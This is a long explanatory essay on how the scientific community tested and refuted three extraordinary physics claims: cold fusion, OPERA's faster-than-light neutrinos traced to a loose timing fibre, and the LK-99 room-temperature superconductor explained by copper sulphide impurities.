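In 2015 Google began funding researchers at several universities and laboratories to retest cold fusion to a high standard. The researchers thought that the scientific community might have dismissed it too early. In 2019 they published their results, which showed no evidence of the effect. They had learned more about metals loaded with large amounts of hydrogen, however, and argued that the field still deserved study for that reason. Their null result carries particular weight because they had modern instruments and several years to work, and had said they were open to finding an effect.

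In August 2025 the chemist Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded work, and his group at the University of British Columbia published a fusion experiment in Nature. They placed a palladium target in a vacuum chamber and fired deuterium ions from a plasma into one side of it, while an electrochemical cell on the other side loaded more deuterium into the metal. The electrochemical loading raised the fusion rate, which they measured by counting neutrons, by about 15% on average.

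The experiment uses the same metal and loading method as the 1989 cells, but it does not confirm the 1989 claim. The incoming ions cause the fusion. An electric field accelerates them to tens of thousands of electronvolts, whereas Fleischmann and Pons put the typical energy of deuterium in their palladium at about 1 electronvolt. Extra deuterium in the target gives the fast ions more nuclei to hit, so more fusion is expected under ordinary nuclear physics. The neutrons also show that the familiar reaction is occurring, while the Utah claim required an unknown reaction that produced almost no neutrons. Berlinguette's group did not claim that electrolysis alone caused fusion, or that the apparatus released more energy than it consumed.

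## Faster-than-light neutrinos at OPERA, 2011 to 2012

Hardly anyone could attempt OPERA's measurement, unlike cold fusion, which any electrochemist with a palladium rod could try. It needed a particle accelerator and a very large detector 730 kilometres apart. CERN supplied the neutrinos, and the OPERA detector was in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy. Three other detectors in the same laboratory, ICARUS, Borexino and LVD, could observe the same beam.

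Physicists had built OPERA to observe one kind of neutrino changing into another in flight, and measuring the neutrinos' speed was a secondary goal. Neutrinos are so light that, at this beam's energy, relativity predicts they travel slower than light by less than one part in 10^19. No clock could detect such a small lag, so any measurable difference from the speed of light would have meant new physics.

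### How OPERA measured the flight time

Light needs about 2.44 milliseconds to cover the distance. To find out whether the neutrinos took less, the team had to know the length of the path, synchronize the clocks at both ends, correct for every delay in the equipment, and work out when the neutrinos had left.

*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives the length of the neutrinos' path as 731,278.0 metres, with an uncertainty of 20 centimetres. Surveyors placed GPS markers at both ends of the motorway tunnel through the Gran Sasso and measured along the tunnel to the detector. Light covers 20 centimetres in 0.67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so the distance was a minor source of error.

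Ordinary GPS receivers would have synchronised the clocks at the two sites only to within about 100 nanoseconds, so in 2008 the team and CERN installed a better receiver and a caesium atomic clock at each. The two receivers observed the same satellites at the same moment, so an error in a satellite's clock affected both readings equally and cancelled out. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the receivers. Its German counterpart later checked the link with portable equipment and found an offset of 2.3 nanoseconds, which the team corrected.

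GPS signals do not reach the Gran Sasso laboratory, which is under a mountain, so the time signal travelled from the surface through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock, and from there to the electronics that recorded each particle. Cables and electronics also delayed the signals at CERN. The team measured each delay separately, often by two methods.

| Part of the timing chain | Delay (ns) | Uncertainty (ns) |
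|---|---|---|
| CERN: reference clock to the device that time-stamps the proton pulse | 10,085 | 2 |
| CERN: proton monitor to the recorder | 580 | 5 |
| Gran Sasso: surface clock to OPERA's master clock | 40,996 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: master clock to the detector electronics | 4,263 | 1 |

Delays in the time signal sent to the underground clock need particular care. If the signal takes longer to arrive than the team believes, the underground clock runs behind the surface clock, and OPERA records too early an arrival time for every neutrino.

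The departure time was harder to establish. CERN fired protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds. The collisions produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos. Any proton in a pulse could have led to the neutrino that OPERA detected, so timing a single neutrino could not reveal an effect of a few tens of nanoseconds.

The team solved this by comparing two distributions. A monitor at CERN recorded how the number of protons rose and fell during each pulse. Adding up these recordings for the pulses that had led to a detected neutrino gave a curve *w*(*t*), the probability density for a neutrino to have set out at time *t* within the pulse. If neutrinos travel at the speed of light, their arrival times minus the travel time of light should follow the same curve. If they all arrive early by δ*t*, the whole distribution shifts by δ*t*. The team looked for the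 value of δ*t* that maximised

*L*(δ*t*) = *w*(*t*₁ + δ*t*) × *w*(*t*₂ + δ*t*) × … × *w*(*t*ₙ + δ*t*),

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the arrival times after subtracting the travel time of light. The steep edges of the pulse are especially informative, because a neutrino from a flat stretch in the middle is compatible with almost any small shift. Simply averaging 16,111 arrivals from a flat pulse would have left a statistical error of about 24 nanoseconds. The fit reduced it to 6.9.

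### The result of September 2011

The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds. The statistical error reflects the limited number of neutrinos, and the systematic error is the team's estimate of how far off its calibrations could be. A lead of 60.7 nanoseconds would put the neutrinos 18 metres ahead of a light pulse on arrival, and their speed would exceed that of light by 2.48 parts in 100,000.

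Adding the squares of the two errors and taking the square root gives a combined error of 10.1 nanoseconds, a sixth of the effect. A random fluctuation as large as the effect would occur about once in a billion measurements. This calculation is only as reliable as the systematic error, which accounts only for the faults the team had thought of, at the sizes it judged likely.

An earlier American experiment, MINOS, had measured a neutrino speed 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000 above that of light over a path of similar length. That agreed with OPERA's result, but it was less than two standard errors from the speed of light, so it offered little support.

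The team did not claim to have overturned relativity. Adam and colleagues ended the preprint by promising to look for "possible still unknown systematic effects that could explain the observed anomaly", and they deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation. CERN announced that OPERA was opening the result to wider scrutiny and that independent measurements were needed. Most physicists expected an error. In *OPERA*, the theorist Matt Strassler (2012) wrote that he could not recall talking to any serious scientist who thought the result was likely to be correct.

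### Supernova 1987A

The first indirect test used observations from February 1987, when astronomers saw a star explode in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 168,000 light-years away. Underground detectors recorded a burst of neutrinos from the explosion about three hours before the first sighting of its light. Ordinary physics explains this head start, since neutrinos escape from a collapsing star at once, while the light emerges only when the shock wave reaches the surface.

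If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the fraction OPERA reported, they would have arrived about 4.2 years before the light (0.0000248 × 168,000 years). Even if their speed accounted for the whole three-hour lead, they would have exceeded the speed of light by only about 2 parts in a billion, some 12,000 times less than OPERA's figure.

A defender of the result could reply that the excess speed might grow with energy. The supernova neutrinos carried about 10 MeV each, while OPERA's averaged 17,000 MeV (17 GeV). If the excess followed a simple power law, it would have to increase at least as fast as energy to the power 1.27 to fit both measurements.

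OPERA's data gave some evidence against the power law. When the team divided a sample of its neutrinos at 20 GeV, the low-energy half arrived 53 ± 19 nanoseconds early and the high-energy half 67 ± 18. The average energies of the two groups differed by a factor of about three, so the power law predicts about four times the lead for the high-energy group. The measured leads are nearly equal, but their errors are too large to exclude the power law firmly. The supernova burst is a stricter test. Its neutrinos had a range of energies, so a speed that depended on energy would have spread them out, but the burst lasted only seconds. A defender of the result therefore needed an effect that rose even more steeply with energy or appeared abruptly between 10 MeV and OPERA's energies.

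The supernova neutrinos that the detectors caught were also mostly of a different type from those in the CERN beam, but this does little to reconcile the supernova observations with OPERA's result. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, point out that experiments on neutrinos changing type would have revealed even far smaller differences in speed between the types.

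### The energy the neutrinos should have lost

Within about a week of the announcement, Cohen and Glashow, both at Boston University, also completed an argument that applied at OPERA's own energies. A charged particle that travels through water faster than light does in water loses energy by giving off Cherenkov radiation, a faint blue glow. Neutrinos have no electric charge, but they interact through the weak nuclear force. A neutrino travelling faster than light does in a vacuum could therefore emit pairs of electrons and positrons, the antiparticles of electrons.

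A neutrino at ordinary speeds cannot do this without violating the conservation of energy and momentum. At the speed OPERA reported, the process becomes possible above about 140 MeV, and nearly all the neutrinos in the beam had more energy than that. Each emission would remove about 78% of a neutrino's energy on average. Cohen and Glashow found that the rate of energy loss rises with the sixth power of the energy. Integrated over the distance from CERN, this gives

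1/*E*⁵ = 1/*E*₀⁵ + 1/*E*_T⁵,

where *E*₀ is the energy at the start, *E* the energy on arrival, and *E*_T about 12.5 GeV for OPERA's speed and distance. A neutrino that started with 17 GeV would arrive with about 12, and one that started with 30 GeV would arrive with 12.5. However energetic it was at CERN, a neutrino could hardly reach Gran Sasso with more than 12.5 GeV.

OPERA had recorded many neutrinos above 20 GeV and used them to look for a dependence on energy. If Cohen and Glashow were right, the September preprint already contained evidence against a faster-than-light interpretation.

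The ICARUS team tested the prediction with neutrinos that its detector had recorded in 2010 and 2011. ICARUS was a tank holding 760 tonnes of liquid argon, in which charged particles leave tracks that the electronics can reconstruct in three dimensions. The test did not require accurate timing. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, simulated the whole journey, because the formula treats the loss as gradual, whereas a real neutrino would lose most of its energy in one or two large steps. They then compared the predictions with the events they had observed:

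| Type of event in ICARUS | Observed | Expected at the speed of light | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino turns into a charged particle | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| Neutrino remains a neutrino | 89 | 93 | 33 |
| Muon neutrino deposits more than 25 GeV | 25 | 18 | Practically none |
| Electron–positron pair along the beam | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

The absence of pairs was the most sensitive part of the test and limited any excess speed to about a two-thousandth of what OPERA had reported. Cohen co-wrote the ICARUS analysis, but other theorists checked the calculation independently. Huo, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited*, reproduced his and Glashow's formulas at relatively low neutrino energies by two methods.

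The test still depended on Cohen and Glashow's assumptions that energy and momentum are conserved in the usual way and that electrons cannot exceed the speed of light. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a type of theory in which fast neutrinos effectively behave like light and emit no pairs. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) explores the possibility that the top speed of both neutrinos and electrons depends on the density of the surrounding matter. The strictest limits on electron speed come from nearly empty space, so both particles might exceed the usual speed of light inside rock. This would also explain why the supernova neutrinos had shown no excess speed.

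A theorist could therefore defend OPERA's result, but only by assuming a second departure from known physics. Most physicists thought an equipment error was much more likely. The indirect tests could not show where that error was.

### The short-pulse run

The statistical fit was an obvious possible source of error. It assumed that a proton late in the pulse was as likely to produce a detected neutrino as one at the beginning. If the target became less effective as it heated up, for example, the detected neutrinos would tend to come from the start of the pulse, and the fit would make them appear to arrive early. The team calculated that heating reduced the target's density by only 0.3%, but a direct test was more convincing.

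From 22 October to 6 November 2011, CERN changed the beam to send protons in bunches about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its bunch and time it individually. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and only 20 neutrinos passed OPERA's selection. But their statistical error was 3.7 nanoseconds, about half that of the original 16,111 neutrinos, because the team knew more precisely when each one had left.

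The neutrinos again appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This practically ruled out the fit, target heating, beam-aiming errors and the processing of the long proton recordings as causes. The run could not reveal a constant error in the GPS link, the survey or the underground clock, because none of these had changed.

### The fibre connector and the fast oscillator

The team spent the autumn checking its analysis and relativity calculations, according to Strassler. It did not start re-examining the timing equipment until December. Strassler suggests that questions from outsiders may have influenced the order of these checks. Outside physicists could point to possible errors in the statistics or the theory, but they had no way of knowing that a connector was loose.

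Between 6 and 8 December, OPERA members measured the delay from the surface clock to the master clock for the first time since 2007. It was about 73 nanoseconds longer than before. They found that the optical fibre was not fully screwed into the box that converted its light pulses into electrical signals. On 13 December they reconnected it, and the delay returned to its old value:

| Date | Measured delay (ns) |
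|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 ± 0.3 |
| December 2011, before reconnection | 41,068.6 ± 0.5 |
| After reconnection | 40,994.1 ± 0.3 |

Every millisecond, a light pulse from the surface entered the box and made a voltage rise. The master clock registered the pulse when the voltage reached 5 volts. The badly connected fibre let less light into the box, so the voltage rose more slowly and reached the threshold about 73 nanoseconds late. The gap in the connector could not itself have caused the delay, because light crosses a small gap almost instantly. The late signal made the underground clock run behind, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. The team had put the uncertainty in the signal's delay at 1 nanosecond, which was reasonable for the 2006 measurement but did not allow for later changes.

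The team found a second fault, which worked in the opposite direction. OPERA recorded data in cycles of 0.6 seconds, and an oscillator in the master clock kept time within each cycle. The oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made neutrinos appear to arrive later than they did. The error grew from zero at the start of a cycle to 74 nanoseconds at the end.

Because of CERN's schedule, the neutrinos tended to arrive towards the beginning of the cycle, especially in the short-pulse run. If they had arrived evenly throughout the cycle, the oscillator would have made them appear 37 nanoseconds late on average, cancelling about half of the fibre's effect. Strassler calls the actual pattern bad luck, because with an even spread in the original run, the neutrinos' apparent lead would have been perhaps half that in the short-pulse run, and the disagreement would have exposed a timing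 problem in November.

### Dating the fault

To explain the September result, the team had to show that the fibre had been loose while OPERA was collecting the original data, from 2009 to 2011. A photograph taken for another purpose in October 2011 showed that the fibre was badly connected. Strassler's account dates the photograph to the 13th in one place and the 8th in another. Both dates are before the short-pulse run began, so that run could no longer count as confirmation. The team found no earlier photograph.

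Cosmic rays provided the missing history of OPERA's timing. They produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in the upper atmosphere, and a few of these are energetic enough to pass through a mountain. OPERA and LVD stood about 160 metres apart underground. The mountain is unusually thin along the line between them, so muons could enter horizontally and cross OPERA and then LVD. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) reports 306 such muons in about 1,200 days of shared data from 2007 to 2012.

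According to the two detectors' clocks, muons reached LVD an average of 616 nanoseconds after OPERA. Travelling 160 metres at nearly the speed of light takes about 530 nanoseconds, and the rest came from a constant difference between the two timing systems. The teams were looking for a change over the years, so this constant difference did not affect the comparison. LVD could time an individual muon only to about 50 nanoseconds, so the teams compared averages over long periods.

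From August 2008 to December 2011, OPERA's clock was 73 ± 9 nanoseconds behind where it was in the months before and after. The shift matched the change in the fibre delay and covered the whole original run. LVD's three sections had separate clocks that stayed synchronised throughout, so the change must have been in OPERA. The comparison did not use the CERN beam, the distance to Geneva or the GPS link between the laboratories, so errors in those could not have affected it.

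The team also used the muons to check its account of the oscillator. If the account was right, the timing error should have risen in a straight line during each 0.6-second cycle, and the loose fibre should have shifted the whole line by a constant amount. At a workshop at Gran Sasso on 28 March 2012, OPERA presented muon data that closely followed the two predicted lines. The neutrino results from the long-pulse and short-pulse runs were also close to the values predicted for neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

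Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults in a revised version of the preprint. Neutrinos in the long-pulse run arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8. Those in the short-pulse run arrived 1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds late. The faults explained both the size and the direction of the original effect, leaving little for a new theory to explain.

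### ICARUS and the experiments of May 2012

By then ICARUS had already published its timing of seven neutrinos from the short-pulse run. The detector had missed the first days of the run because a warning signal from CERN was mistimed by 2 milliseconds. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that the neutrinos arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. OPERA's latest figure at the time, 57.8 nanoseconds, differed from this by more than five times the combined ICARUS error.

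ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA, because it relied on the GPS link that OPERA and CERN had built, on related distance surveys, and on the same timing of the protons at CERN. If one of these had been wrong by 60 nanoseconds, ICARUS should have detected early neutrinos as well. Its result therefore suggested that the error was in equipment the two detectors did not share. The ICARUS team received the time signal through its own underground fibre path, which it had calibrated in December 2011, and used a different kind of detector.

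In May 2012, CERN sent another series of short pulses, and OPERA, ICARUS, Borexino and LVD all measured the flight time. Borexino no longer depended on OPERA's clock link, so an error in the old GPS equipment could not have produced the same result there. *GPS-based CERN-LNGS time link for Borexino* (Caccianiga, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2012) describes the new link, which had been running since March.

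ICARUS recorded 25 neutrinos this time and used four different routes for the time signal. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that they arrived an average of 0.10 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 0.67 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 2.39. At 90% confidence, this ruled out any speed more than 1.35 parts per million above that of light, a limit about an eighteenth of OPERA's original figure. *Measurement of CNGS muon neutrino speed with Borexino* (Alvarez Sanchez, Barzaghi and colleagues, 2012), published that summer, also found no evidence of faster-than-light neutrinos.

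CERN's research director presented the combined results at a conference in Kyoto in June. A short history by the French physics institute IN2P3 treats that conference as the definitive end of the anomaly. By then OPERA had explained its result, and ICARUS had contradicted it.

### The dispute over the announcement

Some OPERA members thought the result too preliminary to publish and did not sign the September preprint. Those who favoured publication could argue that the team had searched for months without finding an error and needed outside help. In response to the preprint, CERN twice altered its beam to test the result, and teams at the neighbouring detectors also measured the neutrinos' speed.

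Strassler credited the team for how it tracked down the faults, but he found it hard to understand why it had not looked sooner. The measurement depended on the master clock, yet nobody had rechecked the fibre delay for four years. OPERA and LVD could also have compared their muons before September, since most of the data already existed. In *Denouement* (2012), Strassler wrote that these checks did not seem exceptionally subtle. His objection is persuasive because the most important check, measuring the fibre delay, took three days and required neither a new beam nor another laboratory.

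Strassler also questioned why OPERA had not disclosed the problem in December. The team reconnected the fibre on the 13th but did not announce a possible fault until 23 February, 72 days later. It had reason to be careful because it did not yet know how long the fibre had been loose or how much the oscillator had offset the error. But it already knew the connector could shift the timing by about as much as the claimed effect, and other physicists were still writing papers to explain that effect.

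OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned at the end of March 2012, after the leaders of the collaboration's member groups had voted on a motion of no confidence. Autiero had presented the result at CERN in September 2011. The experiment continued under new leadership. In December 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reported the collaboration's own measurement from the May run.

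## The LK-99 superconductor, 2023

Many laboratories could try to make LK-99 within a week or two of the announcement because, unlike the OPERA measurement, it required no accelerator or underground detector. The recipe used lead oxide, lead sulphate, copper and phosphorus, and took about three days in a furnace. Researchers also knew what to look for, because physicists agree on what a superconductor does.

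### What a superconductor must show

Electrons in an ordinary metal lose energy by colliding with the lattice of atoms, but in a superconductor they pair up and move without losing energy, as Monash Lens' *Hopes fade for ‘room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues* explains. In 2023, the best materials known superconducted at normal pressure only below about −138 °C. Earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity had failed, and Nature had retracted one by Ranga Dias's group in 2022, so specialists were wary of another.

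To test for zero resistance, experimenters usually attach four contacts to a sample, send a current through the outer two and measure the voltage between the inner two. In a superconductor this voltage should fall to the instrument's noise level, which must be low enough to rule out an ordinary good conductor. *Semiconducting transport in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O sintered from Pb2SO5 and Cu3P* (2023), an early replication attempt from Beihang University in Beijing, warns that bad contacts can produce an apparent zero even when the sample's true resistance is too high for the equipment to measure.

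A superconductor also expels magnetic fields from its interior when it cools below its critical temperature, which is called the Meissner effect. Magnetic susceptibility measures a material's response to a field, and it is −1 for complete expulsion. Many ordinary materials also oppose a field, but thousands of times more weakly, an effect called diamagnetism. A strong enough magnet can lift a diamagnetic frog or strawberry (Harris, 2023, *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests*), so floating is not enough to identify a superconductor.

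### The preprints of 22 July

LK-99 is named after Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim and the year they began studying it at Korea University, 1999. They later founded the Quantum Energy Research Centre, the Seoul start-up behind the claim that LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor. A paper in a Korean journal made this claim in April 2023, but few people noticed it. On 22 July two preprints appeared about two hours apart, with partly overlapping lists of authors.

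In *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) passed 30 milliamps through a piece of LK-99 about a centimetre long and found a sharp change in resistivity at 104.8 °C. Below about 60 °C they saw only noise, which they took to be zero resistance. But the Beihang group noticed that the noise was about 0.1 microvolts in one LK-99 preprint and 0.1 millivolts in the other, a thousand times more. At 30 milliamps, 0.1 millivolts of noise could hide a resistance of about 3 milliohms, roughly a hundred times that of a copper bar the size of the sample.

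As evidence of the Meissner effect, Lee and colleagues compared two samples with graphite, which is diamagnetic. Gram for gram, one responded about 23 times as strongly as graphite and the other about 5,450 times. They argued that only a superconductor could explain such ratios. But the larger ratio is too large even for a superconductor, because a material of LK-99's density that expelled a magnetic field completely would respond only about 540 times as strongly as graphite. A thin sample can exaggerate the reading, but Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) call the value unphysically large in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, a University of Houston study.

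A video showed a flat piece of LK-99 tilting up from a magnet while one edge stayed on the surface. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the levitation was imperfect. They also reported that the voltage across a sample jumped once the current passed a threshold, and that the threshold fell as the temperature or the magnetic field rose. Superconductors behave this way because too much current, heat or magnetic field destroys the superconducting state.

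### The recipe and the copper sulphide it leaves

Lee and colleagues published a recipe with three steps:

1. Heat equal parts of lead oxide and lead sulphate in air at 725 °C for 24 hours, to make the mineral lanarkite (Pb₂SO₅).
2. Heat copper and phosphorus in a sealed, evacuated tube at 550 °C for 48 hours, to make copper phosphide (Cu₃P).
3. Grind the two products together and heat them in another sealed, evacuated tube at 925 °C for between 5 and 20 hours.

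The intended product was lead apatite, a phosphate mineral, with about one in ten of its lead atoms replaced by copper. Lead apatite contains no sulphur, but lanarkite does. Lee and colleagues wrote that the sulphur evaporated during the reaction. It could not leave a sealed tube, though, and the tube also held plenty of copper for it to react with. One way to balance the reaction is

5 Pb₂SO₅ + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + 5 Cu₂S + Pb + 7 Cu.

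Only one of the 18 copper atoms enters the apatite, while ten end up in copper sulphide (Cu₂S). The products are about 63% LK-99, 20% copper sulphide and 16% metallic copper and lead by weight. Real batches varied, but copper sulphide was a foreseeable by-product, and it appeared in the Korean team's own X-ray data.

Other chemists found the instructions incomplete. Ross Colman of Charles University in Prague told Harris that they omitted the dimensions of the equipment and how the temperature should change during each stage. They also left out that the material melts at 925 °C. The Korean team's account was unclear about whether to make the lanarkite in air or in a vacuum. In *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried both at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, and one batch of the final material contained about 5%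 copper sulphide while the other contained about 70%.

### Replication attempts, July and August 2023

The first results appeared nine days after the preprints.

| Date | Laboratory | Sample and measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | National Physical Laboratory, India | Powder with the expected crystal structure, placed on a strong magnet | Weakly magnetic; no expulsion of the field |
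| Late July | Beihang University | Pressed pellets; resistance and magnetisation | A semiconductor with high resistance at room temperature |
| 1 August | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Video of a micrometre-sized flake over a magnet | Partial levitation |
| Early August | Southeast University | A piece about a millimetre across; resistance in fields of up to 9 tesla | Apparent zero resistance, but only below 110 K (−163 °C) |
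| 6 August | Peking University | Small flakes and one larger piece; magnetisation and resistance | Half-levitating flakes; no Meissner effect or zero resistance |
| 7 August | National Physical Laboratory, India | A new sample from purer ingredients | Diamagnetic, but not superconducting |
| 8 August | Institute of Physics, Beijing | Pure copper sulphide and two mixtures with LK-99 | A sharp drop in resistance, but never to zero |
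| 11 August | Max Planck Institute, Stuttgart | Single crystals made without sulphur | Transparent insulators |

The two July results were limited evidence because the samples might have differed from the Korean ones. The Indian team partly addressed this objection with its next sample, whose X-ray pattern was closer to the one in the preprints. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) reports that this sample was not superconducting. Chemists elsewhere varied the synthesis. *On the synthesis methodologies to prepare Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023) describes seven experiments, five in evacuated tubes and two in air, and also reports no superconductivity. *Ferromagnetism and insulating behavior with a logarithmic temperature dependence of resistivity* (2023), from Nanjing University, ruled out room-temperature superconductivity in its samples too.

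*Observation of zero resistance above 100° K in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023), from Southeast University, contradicted the Korean team's claim, although it looked like the best news for them. The sample had a resistance of about 0.1 ohms at room temperature, where a room-temperature superconductor would have none. Even if the low-temperature result was real, LK-99 would have been a less impressive superconductor than materials already known.

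The result was doubtful. Only one of the Southeast group's four syntheses produced it, the equipment could not measure below about 10 microohms, and the group saw no Meissner effect. The apparent zero resistance survived in strong magnetic fields, which the group interpreted as a sign of an unusually robust superconductor. However, above 7 tesla the resistance behaved in a way the group itself called contrary to normal superconductors. A faulty contact might also produce a zero reading regardless of the field, as the Beihang group had warned about the Korean data.

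### Flat bands and how people misread them

Theorists worked even faster than the experimenters. By the end of July, Xing-Qiu Chen's team in Shenyang and Sinéad Griffin, working alone at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had each calculated the energies that electrons would have in LK-99 and found flat bands.

A band is a range of energies available to electrons in a crystal. In most metals an electron's energy depends strongly on its momentum. In a flat band the energy hardly changes with momentum, so the electrons move slowly and the forces between them matter more. If the band lies at the Fermi level, the highest energy that electrons occupy at absolute zero, those forces may lead to superconductivity or magnetism, or prevent the electrons from conducting at all.

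Griffin found flat bands only when copper replaced lead at the less favourable of the two kinds of lead site in the crystal. She said so in her paper, but she announced the result on social media with a clip of Barack Obama dropping a microphone, and LK-99's supporters took it as confirmation. Researchers could misread it too. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes a flat-band calculation as the first theoretical proof that LK-99 was feasible. An engineering preprint about power grids, *The 2023 Development of Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* (2023), cited Griffin as theoretical support and the 110 K measurement as possibly very important evidence.

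The calculations assumed that LK-99 had the structure the Korean team had proposed. They could justify looking for superconductivity in such a crystal, but could not show that anyone had made it or that it superconducted. Later in August, theorists at Princeton and elsewhere calculated that the flat bands were localised, meaning that the electrons in them stay near particular atoms. Jiabin Yu, a member of the team, told Harris that such bands tend to cause magnetism in LK-99 instead of superconductivity. *Metallic states in Pb10(PO4)6O induced by the Cu/O-insertions and carrier doping* (2023) also concluded that the flat bands could not contribute to conduction, and calculated that copper at the more favourable site would make the material a semiconductor.

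The Korean team, Lee and colleagues, measured a crystal volume 0.48% smaller than that of pure lead apatite and proposed that the resulting strain made superconductivity possible. *The crystal structure of Pb10(PO4)6O revisited* (2023) compares LK-99 with another reported form of lead apatite, which is slightly smaller than LK-99. On that comparison, copper does not shrink the crystal. The Stuttgart crystals did contract as their copper content rose, so this objection is weaker than the one about the flat bands. In any case, a contraction of half a per cent is not evidence that a material superconducts.

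### Levitation videos, live streams and amateurs

The Huazhong video became the most watched on the Chinese site Bilibili within a day, and traders on a prediction market briefly put the chance of a successful replication at 60%. Technology shares in South Korea and China rose. Other people posted levitation videos, most of which turned out to be fake. Even the genuine videos were poor evidence, because a viewer could not tell a superconductor from a fragment of ordinary magnetic material. The Huazhong group measured the resistance of its material and found that it was not zero.

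Colman's group in Prague shared its attempt with the public in real time, according to Physics World's *LK-99*, and amateurs streamed theirs on Twitch, a site used mostly for video games, according to Scientific American's *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That’s Fine*. Volunteers kept online tables of who was trying what. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, posted daily updates. Only a few of his fragments responded to a magnet, and an analysis with the University of Southern California found iron and copper sulphide in the material.

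Such reports were more useful than the videos because they included failures and ordinary difficulties. For example, a reader could learn that one batch produced both magnetic and non-magnetic fragments, which made a short clip of a single floating flake much less impressive. But the measurements that changed specialists' minds came from laboratories equipped for X-ray analysis and accurate electrical and magnetic tests, not from the open attempts.

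Andrei Bernevig, a theorist at Princeton, told Harris that social media had been "completely detrimental to progress". He had reason to complain about the rushed claims, but the attention probably drew in more laboratories than a Korean start-up normally would. Colman said his group had joined because it wanted to take part if the breakthrough was real.

Bernevig and the chemist Leslie Schoop first asked what the recipe actually produced. The best crystal in their batch contained at least three components. Laboratories were therefore likely to get different mixtures, and an observation of one fragment might have nothing to do with LK-99 itself.

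### The drop in resistance

Prashant Jain, an Illinois chemist and expert in copper sulphides, recognised the temperature of the drop without making a sample. He knew that Cu₂S changes its structure at about 104 °C. Above this temperature its copper ions move about almost as freely as in a liquid and its electrical resistance is much higher, so the resistance falls sharply as the material cools through the transition. Lee and colleagues had reported their drop at 104.8 °C. "I was almost in disbelief that they missed it," Jain said, as quoted in TechCrunch's *It's official*.

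Zhu and colleagues tested the same idea in the laboratory and posted their results on 8 August. When they cooled a pellet of commercial copper sulphide, its resistivity fall from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres within about four degrees, a factor of more than 2,000. On an ordinary graph, a value that small looks like zero. Both of their mixtures of LK-99 and copper sulphide also changed abruptly at around 370 K (97 °C), including the one with only about 5% copper sulphide. The diamagnetism of the 70% mixture also changed at nearly the same temperature.

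The pellet's transition occurred about 13 degrees higher on warming than on cooling. This lag, called hysteresis, is typical of a change in crystal structure but normally absent from a superconducting transition. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggested that the Korean team measure its samples during both warming and cooling, a simple test that could distinguish the two explanations without new synthesis. The lag may also explain some of the disagreement over copper sulphide's exact transition temperature, for which published values range from about 104 to 127 °C.

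The copper sulphide explanation still had to account for the jump in voltage at high current. Habamahoro and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in November, attached a thermometer to a sample and found that the current was heating it. Once the sample was hot enough, the copper sulphide changed structure and the resistance rose sharply. A warmer sample needs less extra heating to reach the transition, so the threshold current falls as the temperature rises, as Lee and colleagues had observed.

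The Houston study also used the clearest set of comparisons. The group measured LK-99 containing copper sulphide as an impurity, LK-99 made by another route without it, and copper sulphide alone. The electrical and magnetic anomalies appeared when copper sulphide was present, even without LK-99, but the clean LK-99 showed none of them. Its resistivity was above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, making it an excellent insulator.

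A second batch containing copper sulphide changed its resistance at about the expected temperature but in the opposite direction. This remained unexplained, though Habamahoro and colleagues suggested that a different amount of phosphorus in the mixture might be responsible. The batch was resistive on both sides of the transition, so the result does not support the claim of superconductivity, but it does show how much these mixtures varied.

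Chemists also removed the impurity from finished LK-99. The group that washed it out with ammonia was left with a diamagnetic semiconductor.

### The half-levitating flakes

The flakes lifted because of ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism that iron has, and not because of copper sulphide. Guo, Li and Jia (2023), in *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples*, made LK-99 at Peking University and found a few small fragments that tilted up from a magnet much as the Korean sample had. They measured these fragments and found that they were weakly ferromagnetic.

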